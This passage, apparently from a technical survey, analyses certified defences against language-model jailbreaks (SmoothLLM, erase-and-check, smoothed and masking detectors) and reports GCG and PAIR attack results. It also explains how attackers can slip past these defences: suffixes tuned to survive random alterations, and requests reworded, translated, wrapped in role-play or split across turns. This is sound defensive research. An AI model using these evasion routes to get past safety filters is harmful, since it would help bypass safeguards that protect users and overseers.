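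$$P + \alpha' \text{ gets a harmless answer} \iff d_H(\alpha, \alpha') \ge k.$$

So the attack always fails once $k$ or more characters of the suffix have changed, and always works if fewer have.

Erase-and-check's Theorem 1 holds for every suffix of up to $d$ tokens, while the result for SmoothLLM holds for every $k$-unstable suffix, and its proof gives the defender no way to identify those suffixes. Testing a suffix for $k$-instability by trying every possible change is infeasible. The suffixes that Robey and colleagues built for Llama 2 averaged 96 characters, and with their alphabet of 100 characters there are more than $10^{27}$ ways to change exactly eight characters in a suffix of that length.

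Taken literally, the definition is also too strict for almost any real attack. Suppose an attacker finds two working 96-character suffixes for the same request that differ in 90 positions. Changing those 90 characters turns the first suffix into the second, which still works, so the first can't be $k$-unstable for any $k$ up to 90. This does no harm in practice, because random alterations would essentially never turn one suffix into the other, but a usable definition has to describe the effects of random alterations rather than cover every possible string.

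The proof also has a smaller gap. SmoothLLM alters the request as well as the suffix, but the proof counts only the changes in the suffix. It assumes that a few typos in the request won't turn a refusal into an answer. That is usually reasonable, although a misspelt request could be harder for the model to recognise as harmful.

### The defence success probability

Suppose the assumption holds, and let $a$ be the probability that a single altered copy gets a harmless answer. The copies are independent, and SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half of the answers are harmless. The defence success probability is therefore a binomial sum:

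$$\text{DSP} = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}.$$

To find $a$, we need to know how many alterations land in the suffix. Take swap alterations. If the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the suffix, SmoothLLM picks $M = \lfloor qm \rfloor$ positions at random (with $q$ written as a fraction). The number $X$ that fall in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the number of red balls in a handful drawn from a bag:

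$$\Pr[X = i] = \binom{s}{i}\binom{m - s}{M - i} \Big/ \binom{m}{M}.$$

Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ where the correct term is $\binom{s}{i}$, and Pratap and colleagues repeat the error. With $\binom{M}{i}$, the probabilities in the worked example below would add up to about 0.00006 instead of 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) give the correct term in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*.

A random replacement can also happen to be the character that was already there. With $v$ characters in the alphabet, this has probability $1/v$, so

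$$a = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M, s)} \Pr[X = i] \sum_{\ell=k}^{i} \binom{i}{\ell}\frac{(v-1)^{\ell}}{v^{i}}.$$

The inner sum is the chance that at least $k$ of the $i$ replacements actually change the text. The count is different for patch alterations because the positions are next to each other.

For the average Llama 2 attack, which had 168 characters including the 96 in the suffix, the corrected formula gives these probabilities of stopping the attack:

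| $k$ | $q = 5$%, one copy | $q = 5$%, ten copies | $q = 10$%, one copy | $q = 10$%, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.9% | almost 0 | 79% | 99.3% |

In the bottom left, SmoothLLM alters only eight characters, and all eight would have to land in the suffix. The vote makes this worse because it favours whichever outcome is already more likely. Extra copies raise the chance of stopping the attack when $a$ is above one half, but beyond the first few they lower it when $a$ is below one half. If each copy had a 30% chance of a harmless answer, ten copies would stop the attack 15% of the time and twenty copies 5%.

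Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for any defence that votes over random copies. The defence succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$a \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% target, the bound requires $a$ to be at least 0.89. The exact binomial sum reaches 95% at about $a = 0.70$, although they describe the bound as tight. The value of $a$ also still has to be determined for the attack in question, even though their title promises a guaranteed defence.

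An attacker gains little against SmoothLLM by padding the prompt with filler, because a longer prompt gets proportionally more alterations and the expected number that hit the working part of the suffix stays at $q$ times that part's length. SmoothLLM therefore has no limit like the erase length that an attacker could exceed. But the attacker could try to make the suffix withstand more alterations, for example by building in redundancy. This would raise $k$, and the result weakens quickly as $k$ grows.

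### Attack success fades instead of stopping

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna are $k$-unstable. They built attacks for 500 harmful requests with GCG and with PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt in fluent language until another answers it. They then altered more and more characters in each attack and measured how often the attacks still worked.

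There was no number of changes at which the attacks suddenly failed. Success fell steeply at first and then levelled off, and a curve of the form

$$r(j) = A e^{-bj} + c$$

fitted well, where $j$ is the number of altered characters. Their explanation is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each alteration has an independent probability $p$ of hitting one, the chance that $j$ alterations all miss is $(1-p)^j$, which is $e^{-bj}$ with $b = -\ln(1-p)$. The constant $c$ is the success rate that remains however many characters change.

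For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted attack success rate after $j$ swap alterations was $0.292e^{-0.376j} + 0.013$, which corresponds to about a 31% chance per alteration of hitting a critical character. For patch alterations, it was $0.165e^{-0.112j} + 0.043$. After ten alterations, the fitted rate is 2% for swaps, which are scattered, and nearly 10% for patches. A patch is contiguous, so it can miss the critical characters altogether.

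They therefore replace the strict definition with a probabilistic one. A suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if

$$\Pr\left[\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters changed}\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the probability is over SmoothLLM's random alterations. This also closes the gap about typos in the request, because the alterations include those. A single copy then gets a harmless answer with probability

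$$a \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k],$$

and the binomial sum works as before. The bound gives the defence no credit for copies with fewer than $k$ changes, although many of those would fail too. A tighter version estimates that credit from the fitted curve.

### How many copies a 95% target needs

Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider an organisation that wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time. It accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the swap curve falls below 5% at $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters and the suffix has 100. With $q$ at 10%, SmoothLLM alters 24 characters in each copy. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough.

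Ten are far more than the formula asks for. On average, ten of the 24 alterations land in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 0.978. Multiplying by 0.95 gives $a \ge 0.929$, and the binomial sum then gives:

| Copies | Defence success probability, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

Two copies are enough. They do better than three because a tie counts as harmless, so an attack must succeed on both copies when there are two, but on only two when there are three. Even one copy nearly reaches the target, at just under 95% with the tighter bound. Kumarappan and Mehrotra read their answer off a graph that uses $k = 8$ instead of 6. This lowers $a$ to 0.82, but two copies still reach 96.8%.

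SmoothLLM has performed worse in practice than these percentages suggest. When Robey and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 with two copies and the same 10% rate of swap alterations, GCG succeeded 3.1% of the time, while the formula predicts about 0.5%. The two teams generated their own suffixes and their prompts differed in length, but using Robey and colleagues' average lengths barely changes the prediction.

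A likely reason is that $\varepsilon$ is an average over many suffixes, while the definition applies to a single suffix. Suppose that 93% of suffixes always fail when altered and 7% always survive. The average single-copy rate is then 0.93, about the same as in the example. But the defence would stop only 93% of attacks however many copies it used, because the other 7% would survive every vote, and the organisation would miss its target. The real mix is probably somewhere between this case and one in which every suffix fails at the same rate.

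The average also includes suffixes that never worked. The fitted curve starts at about 30% for an unaltered suffix and falls to 4.4% after six changes, so roughly one in seven of the suffixes that worked initially would still work after six changes. A defender who wants an estimate for dangerous suffixes should measure $\varepsilon$ on those alone.

### Why a fitted $\varepsilon$ doesn't bind a new attack

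The probability in the definition comes from the defender's random alterations. The attacker can choose a suffix after the defender has fixed $k$, $\varepsilon$, $q$ and $N$, and can search for one that survives those alterations, for example by testing each candidate on a batch of altered copies and keeping the one that works on the most. The new suffix could survive half of all alterations even if the defender's earlier measurement of 5% was accurate for the old attacks.

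Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge this limit. Their curves differ by model, attack and type of alteration, and they advise refitting them for each combination. They also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the altered copies. PAIR's success fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, so a defender who had calibrated on GCG would have been wrong about PAIR, an attack that already existed. With patch alterations on Llama 2, GCG's fitted success rate never drops below 4.3%, so no choice of $k$ could certify $\varepsilon = 0.04$ from that curve.

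Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defence. GCG needs gradients, which can't be computed through SmoothLLM because it alters characters at random and takes a vote. They therefore built a stand-in that alters tokens instead, optimised suffixes against the average over its altered copies, and used those suffixes on the real SmoothLLM. They worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

This evidence is useful but covers only one search method. An attacker doesn't need gradients, and Chen and colleagues had more success without them. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR query the defended model directly, PAIR's success rate against SmoothLLM rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5, a modest gain that required no redesign of the attack.

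For detectors that take a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, there are proofs that cover every change of up to a stated number of characters. These proofs are based on the measured vote for a given prompt rather than on an assumption about how the attack behaves.

### Protection in tests

In 2023 Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate below 1% on seven models. For each model they tried many values of $N$ and $q$ and reported the best combination, which a defender couldn't have picked in advance. The attack also rarely succeeded on some of the models even without a defence. The suffixes came from Vicuna, and they worked on the two undefended Claude models less than 2% of the time.

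A later comparison used fixed settings, with ten copies and $q = 5$%, on the requests from JailbreakBench. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack and model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM did no better against GCG than a perplexity filter, which needs one pass through the prompt, whereas SmoothLLM generates ten answers. It did better than the filter against PAIR, roughly halving the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. That is a larger reduction than one might expect from adding typos to fluent text, but PAIR still succeeded on a quarter of the requests to GPT-4 and nearly half of those to Vicuna.

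All these models are now old, and later tests have been less favourable. Lin and colleagues found that GCG still succeeded 8.6% of the time against a smaller Vicuna with SmoothLLM. On Qwen2.5, a newer model, SmoothLLM lowered GCG's success rate only from 19.4% to 12%, PAIR's from 32% to 24%, and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, from 60% to 53%. Lin and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, so they had no particular reason to find SmoothLLM's best settings. But Pratap and colleagues, who weren't proposing a rival defence, saw no average benefit against fluent jailbreaks.

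Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) also claim less in the journal version of *SmoothLLM*. They describe "improved robustness", and they dropped the abstract's promise of attack success rates below one percentage point.

### Worse answers to ordinary questions

SmoothLLM gives the model only versions of the user's prompt that are full of typos, so harmless questions often get worse answers.

Robey and colleagues measured SmoothLLM's effect on accuracy using multiple-choice tests. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence and 62.1% with 5% of characters swapped and ten copies. Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the defence removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing. Patch alterations reduced the score less, to 70.3% with 20 copies.

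The SmoothLLM paper describes its results on another test, OpenBookQA, as particularly close to the undefended ones, which is fair at $q = 2$%. At 5%, Llama 2's score fell from 33.8% to between 23% and 29%. The questions have four options, so most of those scores are about what a model would get by guessing.

Tasks with precise instructions suffer more. Lin and colleagues used 541 prompts that state checkable requirements, and measured how often the answers met them:

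| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 38.1% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Llama 2 | 36.6% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 61.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 44.0% | 47.2% |

One of the prompts asks for a letter to a friend in all lowercase letters. When the researchers altered a few of its words, the model wrote a good letter but used capitals.

The erase-and-check column is surprising given the low false-alarm rates in the previous section. Erase-and-check passes accepted prompts to the model unchanged, so any loss must come from blocked prompts, and it would have to have blocked about half of the prompts in this test on Vicuna. This could be partly because detailed instructions are longer than the essay questions that Kumar and colleagues used. Against PAIR, the same erase-and-check setup cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 6%, while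 SmoothLLM cut it to 52%.

Robey and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss by using the altered copies only for the vote and then answering the unaltered prompt. They report that this restored the instruction-following scores and hardly changed attack success. However, the rule they printed can't be the one they ran. It returns the answer to the unaltered prompt unless the judge labels the answer to every copy harmful. If the model refused every copy of an attacked prompt, SmoothLLM would therefore return the model's answer to the original attack.

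The condition is probably reversed. If the model answers the unaltered prompt only when all $N$ copies got answers, an attack gets through with probability at most $(1-a)^N$. One refused copy is then enough to block the prompt, much as one alarm is in erase-and-check, and this rule will also block some harmless prompts. Lin and colleagues use a milder rule, in which the model answers the unaltered prompt if more than half of the copies got answers.

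*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the copies easy for the model to read by rewording the prompt, for instance by paraphrasing or summarising it, instead of scrambling its characters. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a version that learned which kind of rewording to use kept Vicuna's instruction-following score at 35.4%, close to the undefended 38.1%, and PAIR succeeded 22% of the time. Lin and colleagues' own method, which scrambles each copy before rewording it, scored slightly better on both measures, at 36.7% and 20%. However, the formula for the defence success probability doesn't apply to rewording. A paraphrase can change every character of a suffix or keep its meaning intact, so the number of altered characters no longer predicts whether the attack will break.

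## Detectors that average over randomly altered copies

Randomized smoothing classifies a prompt by averaging a detector's verdicts on many randomly altered copies. Its proof starts from the average for the original request, which the defender can measure. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, the resulting certificate doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. The method comes from image classification, where the result is usually decided by majority vote, but a majority vote is a poor choice for harmful prompts.

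### Why a majority vote certifies so little

Kumar and colleagues show this by using a majority vote in their own procedure. As in suffix mode, the filter checks the full text and $d$ versions with tokens missing from the end. The procedure now flags the text only if the filter labels more than half of these $d+1$ versions harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds $l$ tokens. Then $l$ of the checked versions still contain part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter labels them all safe. The other $d+1-l$ versions are the original request and shortened pieces of it, and they have to form a majority by themselves. That is possible only if $l$ is at most half of $d$. Theorem 2 of the paper therefore limits the longest suffix that the vote could certify to

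$$|\alpha| \le \min\left(s-1,\ \left\lfloor \frac{d}{2} \right\rfloor\right),$$

where $s$ is the number of versions that the filter flags when there is no suffix.

Even this limit overstates what the vote can certify. Whenever $s-1$ is the smaller term, $s$ falls short of a majority, so the vote misses the request without any attack. With $d = 5$, "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock" has six versions, the shortest of which is "Tell me how". A sensible filter would flag one or two of them, but a majority is four. A larger $d$ doesn't help, because it cuts away more of the request. Certifying ten added tokens requires $d = 20$, and the filter must then flag an average AdvBench request even when only its first six tokens are left.

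Kumar and colleagues calculated the highest certified accuracy that the vote could have reached on 50 AdvBench requests. For suffixes of any meaningful length, it was far below that of erase-and-check.

This difficulty goes away if flagging a single copy as harmful is enough to flag the whole prompt. The filter then only has to classify $P$ itself as harmful, so $d = 20$ covers 20 added tokens regardless of how the filter classifies the fragments. The vote would also protect safe prompts against attack, but a harmful-prompt filter has little need for that.

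Both rules set a threshold on the share of flagged versions. The threshold is one half for the vote and anything below $1/(d+1)$ for the single alarm. Chen and colleagues (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) combine random alterations with a threshold close to zero.

### The smoothed score

Let $z$ be a randomly altered copy of a prompt $X$, and let $f(z)$ be 1 if the base filter labels the copy harmful and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is the average verdict over all possible copies:

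$$g(X) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[f(z)\right].$$

The detector flags $X$ if $g(X)$ reaches a threshold $\theta$.

Chen and colleagues alter the copies in two ways, each of which changes a token with probability $\beta$. Masking replaces the token with a mask marker, and random replacement swaps it for another token from the vocabulary. Because many models handle damaged text badly, a second model called a purifier first tries to restore each copy. A language model then acts as the filter and judges the result, with instructions to answer "safe" when in doubt. The proof treats the purifier and filter as a single function $f$ and makes no assumptions about how either works.

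Suppose the original request has a score of $p_A$, and an attacker changes $r$ of its tokens. Finding the lowest score the attacked prompt could have is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with items of different weights and values. The items are all the possible altered copies. An item's weight is the probability of getting that copy from the original request, and its value is the probability of getting it from the attacked prompt. The filter flags copies with a total weight of $p_A$, but nobody knows which ones, so the worst case is the set with that weight and the smallest total value. Sorting the copies by value per unit of weight and taking the lowest first, until their total weight reaches $p_A$, gives this set.

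With masking, the sorting is easy because there are only two groups. If at least one changed position is still visible, the copy shows an original token that the attacked prompt doesn't contain, so the copy has no value. If the mask hides all $r$ changed positions, the copy is equally likely to come from either prompt. The probability of that is $\beta^r$. The worst-case filter spends as much of its weight as it can on the worthless copies, which weigh $1 - \beta^r$ in total. Only the remainder counts, so

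$$g(\text{attacked prompt}) \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^r).$$

(Chen and colleagues write $d$ for the number of changed tokens.)

For example, if $\beta = 0.25$ and a filter flags 99% of the copies of a request, the score is still at least 0.0525 after the attacker changes two tokens. The bound falls to about 0.0056 for three tokens. For four it is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

No method could prove a better bound from $p_A$ alone, because some filter consistent with the defender's measurements performs exactly as badly as the bound allows. At the noise levels used here, random replacement gives a bound at least as good for the same $p_A$, but the two bounds are nearly identical with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

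### A ceiling of seven tokens

The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the bound stays at or above the threshold. Rearranging gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 - p_A + \theta)}{\log \beta} \right\rfloor.$$

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold $\theta$ using harmless prompts from MTBench, a collection of test questions for chatbots. They made 100,000 altered copies of each prompt. If the filter flags none of a prompt's copies, the true share of flagged copies is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence, and they set $\theta$ to that number.

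For each harmful request they made a million copies. The best possible result is that the filter flags all of them, which shows with 99% confidence that $p_A$ is at least $1 - 4.6 \times 10^{-6}$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the certificate then requires

$$0.25^r \ge 4.6 \times 10^{-6} + 4.6 \times 10^{-5} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

At most seven tokens satisfy this, since $0.25^7 \approx 6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ is above the threshold and $0.25^8 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ is below it. More copies wouldn't raise the limit, because $0.25^8$ is too small by itself.

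With Llama-3-8B as the filter, the average radius at this setting was 6.57, close to the ceiling. A radius of seven requires the filter to be consistent enough to label at most six of the million copies safe.

The experiment's design explains much of this consistency. To represent suffix attacks, the researchers added 20 repetitions of a padding string after each request and masked only tokens after the request's tenth. An average AdvBench request has about 16 tokens, so most of it was visible in every copy.

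When they altered the whole prompt, the radii were much smaller. The table gives averages for masking with Llama-3-8B, next to the ceilings that the formula implies:

| $\beta$ | Ceiling | Radius with first ten tokens fixed | Radius over the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 | 0.94 |
| 1 | none | infinite | 0 |

Heavier masking raises the ceiling in both settings, but when applied to the whole prompt, it also hides the words that make the request harmful, so the filter misses more copies and the radius shrinks. Repeating each request five times in the same prompt raised the whole-prompt radii to 3.88 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.84 at $\beta = 0.25$, close to the ceilings, because a mask rarely hides the same word in every repetition.

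### What a radius of two or six tokens covers

In Chen and colleagues' main results for random replacement, on 50 AdvBench requests, a detector based on GPT-4o reached an average certified radius of 2.02 over the whole prompt at $\beta = 0.1$. Replacing any two tokens of a typical request would therefore not get it past the detector. Erase-and-check offers no guarantee against replaced words, so the two methods provide different kinds of protection. The certified radius can't be very large for a short request, because replacing a few critical words changes what the request asks for.

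Other filters did worse, with 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna. With GPT-4o as the purifier, Llama-3-8B's radius under masking rose from 1.82 to 2.76, but Vicuna and Llama-3, used as purifiers, followed the restoring instructions so poorly that nothing could be certified. Chen and colleagues also applied random character noise, as in SmoothLLM, to a detector. With GPT-4o this gave a radius of 3.84 characters, without assuming that attacks are fragile.

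In the setting with ten fixed tokens, random replacement gave Llama-3-8B an average radius of 6.41. This radius counts replacements inside a padded region of fixed length. Chen and colleagues state that it doesn't certify the length of an arbitrary added suffix, and that their certificates don't cover insertions or deletions. One reason is that an inserted token shifts everything after it. If "velvet" is added in front of "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock", a position-by-position comparison finds a different word in every place, so a single insertion can count as many replacements. Even if a suffix only overwrote padding, the usual 20-token attack would be far outside the radius.

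### The price of a low threshold

The certificates exist only because the threshold is so low. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average whole-prompt radius for three of their filters at $\beta = 0.1$ with higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The collapse at 0.1 follows from the bound for masking. If the attacker changes one token, the guaranteed score is at most $\beta = 0.1$, and it reaches that value only if the filter flags every possible copy, which no finite sample can establish. A majority vote has a threshold of 0.5, so it would need $\beta$ above 0.5 to certify against one changed token and above 0.9 to certify against seven.

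The low threshold makes the detector slow to run. If an attack pushes the score down to $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, only about one altered copy in 22,000 looks harmful, and the defender needs 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of seeing at least one. So in practice the certified detector flags a prompt if any of 100,000 randomly altered copies looks harmful. At DistilBERT's speed of about three milliseconds per check, that would take five minutes per prompt, not counting the purifier's running time.

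The defender must also compute the certificates, but only once. Each combination of filter and noise needed a million copies of each of the 50 requests, and the full set of experiments took roughly two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 GPUs. Using 100,000 copies would have given the same average radii in the comparison above, but using 10,000 would have lowered them to about 1.4. By contrast, certifying erase-and-check with DistilBERT took one filter call per test request.

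As in erase-and-check, a single altered copy that looks harmful can get a safe prompt flagged. If each word of "How do I make sure nobody can pick my neighbour's lock?" is masked with probability 0.25, about one copy in 1,900 hides exactly the words "make sure nobody can". That share is eleven times the threshold, and a purifier might well fill the gap with words that turn the prompt into a request for lock-picking instructions. Chen and colleagues had no false alarms on the prompts they used to set the threshold, but they point out that those prompts can't also serve as an independent test.

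Other certified safety filters also use thresholds far below one half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the knapsack argument to filters that read text and images together. Its certificate covers an attacker who replaces a limited number of tokens and also shifts the image's pixel values by a limited amount. Certifying text and image separately doesn't provide this guarantee, because an attack may stay within both limits and still change the joint verdict.

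### Masking everything after the request

At $\beta = 1$ with the first ten tokens fixed, the mask hides every other token in every copy, so nothing an attacker writes after those ten can affect the filter's verdict. The radius is infinite if the filter flags the ten tokens and zero if it doesn't. The infinite average in the earlier table is not very informative, because one request with an infinite radius is enough to produce it.

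This is close to what Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, does when it deletes a suffix. Chen and colleagues describe erase-and-check as smoothing in which the altered copies are shortened texts and the threshold is so low that one harmful copy is enough to flag the prompt. Chen and colleagues' own suffix certificates approach the same behaviour as $\beta$ approaches 1.

The two methods still differ in where they cut the prompt. The masked detector always cuts after the tenth token, which is too early for many requests and too late for others. Erase-and-check tries every cut within $d$ tokens of the end. Chen and colleagues show why trying every cut matters with the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens, which undoes a two-token suffix but can fail against a one-token suffix.

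### Random dropping and inserted tokens

If a defence drops tokens instead of masking them, the remaining tokens close up, so an insertion no longer shifts the rest of the prompt. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, drop tokens in this way and use the chatbot's own refusals to detect harmful prompts. The system rejects a prompt if the chatbot refuses it. Otherwise, it makes 20 copies, drops a random 30% of the tokens from each, and has the chatbot start answering each one. If more than 20% of these answers open with a refusal, the system rejects the prompt. If not, the user gets the answer to the unaltered prompt.

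Their theorem covers one block of $M$ tokens that an attacker inserts anywhere in a request of $N$ tokens. Let $p$ be the share of tokens dropped, $t$ the share of refusals that triggers a rejection, and $K = (N+M)(1-p)$ the number of tokens kept. The chance that at least one inserted token survives is

$$c = 1 - \binom{N}{K} \Big/ \binom{N+M}{K}.$$

To apply the theorem, the defender inserts a block of $M$ placeholder tokens at each possible position in the request, drops tokens at random, and measures how often the chatbot refuses. If the refusal rate is above $t + c$ for every position, the system will reject the request with any $M$ tokens in place of the placeholders, provided that it uses enough copies and drops enough tokens to remove the whole block.

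Like the masking bound, this bound needs no assumption about the attack, but with the default settings it covers at most one inserted token. For $M = 1$, $c$ is 0.7, so the chatbot has to refuse more than 90% of the thinned copies. For $M = 2$, $c$ is above 0.91, so $t + c$ exceeds 1 and no refusal rate is high enough. To cover 20 tokens with the same $t$, the system would have to drop more than 92% of the prompt. A 16-token request with a 20-token suffix would then keep fewer than three of its 36 tokens.

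The defence did much better in tests than the theorem can explain. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 98.7% to 10.7%, and the rate for popular handwritten jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 fell from 82% to 8%. Vicuna still answered 98.7% of harmless requests, compared with 99.3% before. The defence added less than 20% to the running time, because it generates only the first few words of each test answer. When Cao and colleagues aimed two automated attacks at the defended system, neither succeeded once. They suspect that the fixed refusal message gave the searches no information about which changes to the prompt were helping, so this result is weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

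Dropping each token independently at random makes the proof stronger. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this kind of smoothing for sequence classifiers, along with adjustable thresholds. Its certificates use edit distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the method to text classifiers with more than two labels, and *AdaptDel* (2025) allows the deletion rate to vary.

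For an attacker who only adds tokens, the argument is short. Suppose the detector drops each token with probability $\beta$ and the attacker has added $l$ tokens, scattered anywhere. With probability $\beta^l$ all of them disappear, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of $P$. Therefore

$$g(\text{attacked prompt}) \ge \beta^l\, g(P).$$

This bound has no subtracted term, so the filter can be much less consistent. With $\beta = 0.25$ and Chen and colleagues' threshold, the bound covers seven added tokens if the filter flags about 76% of the copies of $P$. The masking certificate for seven replaced tokens required the filter to flag all but six copies in a million.

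The number of copies also doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, whereas erase-and-check in infusion mode becomes impractical on long prompts. But random sampling needs fewer checks only for requests that the filter recognises with words missing. Suppose the filter flags a 16-token request only when it is complete, and the attacker scatters 20 tokens through it. At the best possible dropping rate, about one copy in 55 billion is exactly the original request. Infusion mode also needs about 55 billion checks for this prompt, so random sampling doesn't reduce the work.

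### Stratified ablation and a proof that doesn't match its theorem

Masking can also damage the parts of a prompt that the application supplies, such as the template around the user's message. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes stratified ablation, which leaves those parts intact. For each copy of the prompt, the defence keeps a random $k$ of the $N$ tokens in the user's text and prevents the model from attending to the others. It then refuses or complies according to a majority vote across the copies. Because ordinary models handle such sparse text badly, the researchers also fine-tune the model on thinned prompts, which they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

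If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens of the user's text, a copy contains none of them with probability

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Under the paper's theorem, the verdict is stable if the winning label leads the other by more than $1 - 2\rho$. However, the proof establishes this only for a lead of more than $2(1-\rho)$, a much stricter condition. A lead can't be larger than 1, so the proved condition can be met only if $\rho$ is above one half.

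At the recommended setting, the model keeps 70% of the tokens, so $\rho$ is at most 0.3 for even a single replaced token, and the proof certifies nothing. The printed condition can't be right, because a replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, and the attacker wins the vote if the model complies whenever that token is present.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at 70%. Even the printed condition allows at most seven tokens with their 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. If the model keeps only 10% of the tokens, the proved condition allows up to six replacements, but the reported median is 28. Keeping so few tokens is hardly practical, since the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 34% at that setting and 68% at the recommended one.

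The proof also covers only replacements, although the paper describes an attacker who can also insert and delete tokens. The measured results don't depend on the theorem. GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, so the defence may well be useful in practice. Replacing the majority vote with a threshold near zero would restore a certificate for a few replaced tokens, but could cause more false alarms.

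### The three guarantees side by side

SmoothLLM takes a vote over independently altered copies, whereas erase-and-check neither samples nor votes, although Pratap and colleagues treat both as smoothing certificates that work by such a vote. The table compares both methods with a masking detector of the kind that Chen and colleagues certify. For SmoothLLM, it uses the weaker assumption that Kumarappan and Mehrotra introduced to replace Robey and colleagues' strict one.

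| | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Smoothed detector with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | The filter's verdict on the attacked prompt | The vote on the main model's answers | The filter's average verdict over altered copies |
| Assumption | The filter flags the original request | The attack usually fails once $k$ of its characters change | None about the attack; the filter's score on the original request must be high |
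| Changes covered | Up to $d$ added tokens, placed as the chosen mode allows | Suffixes of any length that fit the assumption | Up to $r$ replaced tokens, with no insertions |
| Calls per prompt | 21 filter calls for a 20-token suffix; 531 for one block anywhere in a 36-token prompt | About ten full answers from the main model | About 100,000 filter calls at the published threshold |
| Kind of promise | Certain for every attack in the set, if the filter is deterministic | A probability of success, if the attack is as fragile as assumed | A minimum score for every attack in the set, with 99% confidence for each request |

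## Why reworded requests are not covered

Theorem 1 holds because one of the deletions in erase-and-check recovers the original request $P$ from the attacked prompt. Deletion cannot add or reorder tokens, so if an attacker rewords the request, no deletion can produce $P$, in any mode or for any erase length $d$.

For example, "What opens next door's house without a key?" requests much the same information as "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock", but the two have no words in common. If each word counts as one token, infusion mode with $d = 8$ would try all 256 ways of deleting words from the question, and none of the results would contain "pick" or "lock".

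Translating the request has the same effect. If an attacker copies the request word for word into a role-play story, the story counts as added tokens, though usually far more than $d$. If a character in the story asks for the same thing in different words, the prompt no longer contains $P$. An attacker can also split a request over several turns, for instance by asking how a lock works and later what locksmiths do when a customer has lost the key. $P$ does not appear in any single message or in all the messages joined together.

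The other guarantees don't cover rewording either. The question about next door's house changes all eight words, but the best smoothed detector was certified against an average of about two replaced tokens per request. SmoothLLM's formula applies to attacks that fail after a few characters change, and a fluent question usually still works with some typos.

### When the filter recognises the new wording

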